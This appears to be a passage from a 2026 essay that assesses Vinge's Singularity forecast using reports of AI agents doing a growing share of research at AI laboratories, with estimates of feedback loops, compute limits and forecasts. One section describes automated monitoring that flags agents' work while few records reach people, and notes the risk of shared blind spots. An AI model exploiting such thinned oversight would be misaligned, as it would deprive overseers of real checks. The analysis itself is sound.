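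A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the tasks. The ratings may be biased because an AI model judged how much AI models had contributed, but a consistent bias would explain the sharp rise since February less well than it would explain the overall level of AI contribution.

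The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company improves its models. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the other work took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect is probably larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work.

The number of AI workers is growing quickly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), a February post from the American think tank FAI, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars a day in late August,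 according to a chart that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced.

These figures show L growing, but they provide little information about λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of agents makes research only ten times as fast, even if each agent is as good as a person.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no further growth in human staff or computing power. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and ask how much each additional point has to raise research productivity. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

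1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has about tripled each year, and so have the people and computers that go into research. In Jones's model this makes λ and β about equal.
2. Without extra people or computers, AI would have to supply the growth in research effort. Each tripling of efficiency would have to bring about at least a tripling of effort.
3. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
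4. For seven points to triple research effort, each would have to raise it by roughly 15 per cent.
5. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as the staff poll suggests, each point was worth about 9 per cent.

On these figures, AI research is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Seven points at 9 per cent each do not quite double research effort. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the whole period to meet the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably also too high, and it covers only human work, whereas research also depends on computing power.

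But the conclusion is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold figure is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below 9. With 2.5 times, which they cite for the initial training of the largest models, it rises to about 18 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earliest. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

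Measures of ability alone can't show whether gains feed on themselves. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with seven months before, but Burtsev points out that enough money and computing power can produce fast progress without any self-amplification. Ord adds that a measure of this kind can rise without limit while little else changes. If a system's chance of making a mistake in an hour falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent, the average time between mistakes rises from about 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000. If the chance falls to zero, the average time becomes infinite, even though the system has only become perfectly reliable at tasks it could mostly do already.

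### Compute, experiments and human review

More AI researchers need more computing power, both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments and other training. If a laboratory runs a hundred times as many researchers on the same computers, each has at most a hundredth as much for experiments. Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, but some algorithms pay off only at large scale. In an extreme version of this, an AI system's capability is

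C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further adds nothing until the laboratory buys more computers.

AI may also speed up only part of the process, in which case the remaining parts limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls at whatever AI can't yet improve. They think AI will most easily improve the parts where a researcher can quickly check whether a change has worked.

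Money can relieve a shortage of computers. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computers, which are used to develop better models. This loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software, because somebody has to build the factories and data centres, and it depends on customers and investors as well as researchers. It can also meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

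Human review is a different sort of limit, because a company can remove it by checking less. Anthropic found that when Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. It now has Claude review proposed changes as well, and estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Monitoring is similar, with an automated system flagging about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person. Most of the checking therefore no longer waits for people. More human review would make a laboratory safer if the automated reviewers shared the agents' blind spots, but it would also make the laboratory slower than its competitors, and Vinge expected competition to favour the less careful.

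### People and agents as one system

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor by itself. No laboratory has built such a system. Burtsev instead considers the whole research system, including its staff, computers and testing procedures, which can amplify its own improvements while people still do some of the work. Engelbart would have recognised bootstrapping in a laboratory whose main product is also its main research tool.

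On the evidence of 2026, "people and agents improving together" is the better description of these laboratories. People choose the problems and decide which results to trust, and Claude performed weakly at the points where researchers had chosen well, which suggests that human judgement still adds something. But the agents get better with each new model and their numbers can multiply within months, while people still learn at the usual human speed.

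The agents may also weaken the human part of the network. One Anthropic employee said that work used to depend on small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, and that asking Claude is faster but loses a chance to collaborate. If people stop talking to one another about their work, a laboratory could gain 30,000 agents but lose some of the conversations in which its staff corrected and taught each other.

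How long people remain necessary depends largely on where new ideas come from. Klainerman accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly modifies its own programming software, and some of the changes make it better at further modifications. But he asks what measure of success a machine could have followed to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, major improvements in AI that need new ideas will still come from people.

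Anthropic answers a similar objection by saying that such ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both the objection and the answer could be right. AI would then speed up the work between breakthroughs and use up each new idea sooner. Growth would come in spurts, with pauses until human scientists found the next idea. If agents learned to find new ideas too, the pauses would shorten and there would be less reason to call the system a partnership.

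### How Vinge's forecast stands in October 2026

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has a little over four years left. He also forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, when no system came close to outperforming people in all areas.

The Singularity in Vinge's sense has not arrived, because greater-than-human intelligence does not yet drive progress. AI systems surpass people at some parts of research, but at Anthropic they lead about a quarter of the work, under supervision and towards goals that people set. Human models of the future have not obviously failed either, although forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while practised forecasters gave a median of 8 per cent. In May 2026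 Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. That event is closer to what Vinge had in mind, but Clark helps to run a company that is trying to build such systems.

Small differences in the trend lead to very different results by 2030. In early 2026 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If that length doubles every seven months, it will reach a little under two years of full-time work by the end of 2030, and if it doubles every four months, more than a century. Neither figure would prove that a system was generally superhuman, but only the faster trend makes Vinge's date look likely.

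Politics could also decide the outcome. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace and President Trump rejected new rules. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one laboratory would only change which one leads. Vinge argued that competition would make any such restraint fail. If the laboratories and their governments agree on a pause that each can verify, the Singularity could fail to arrive in the period he predicted, for a reason his 1993 argument ruled out.
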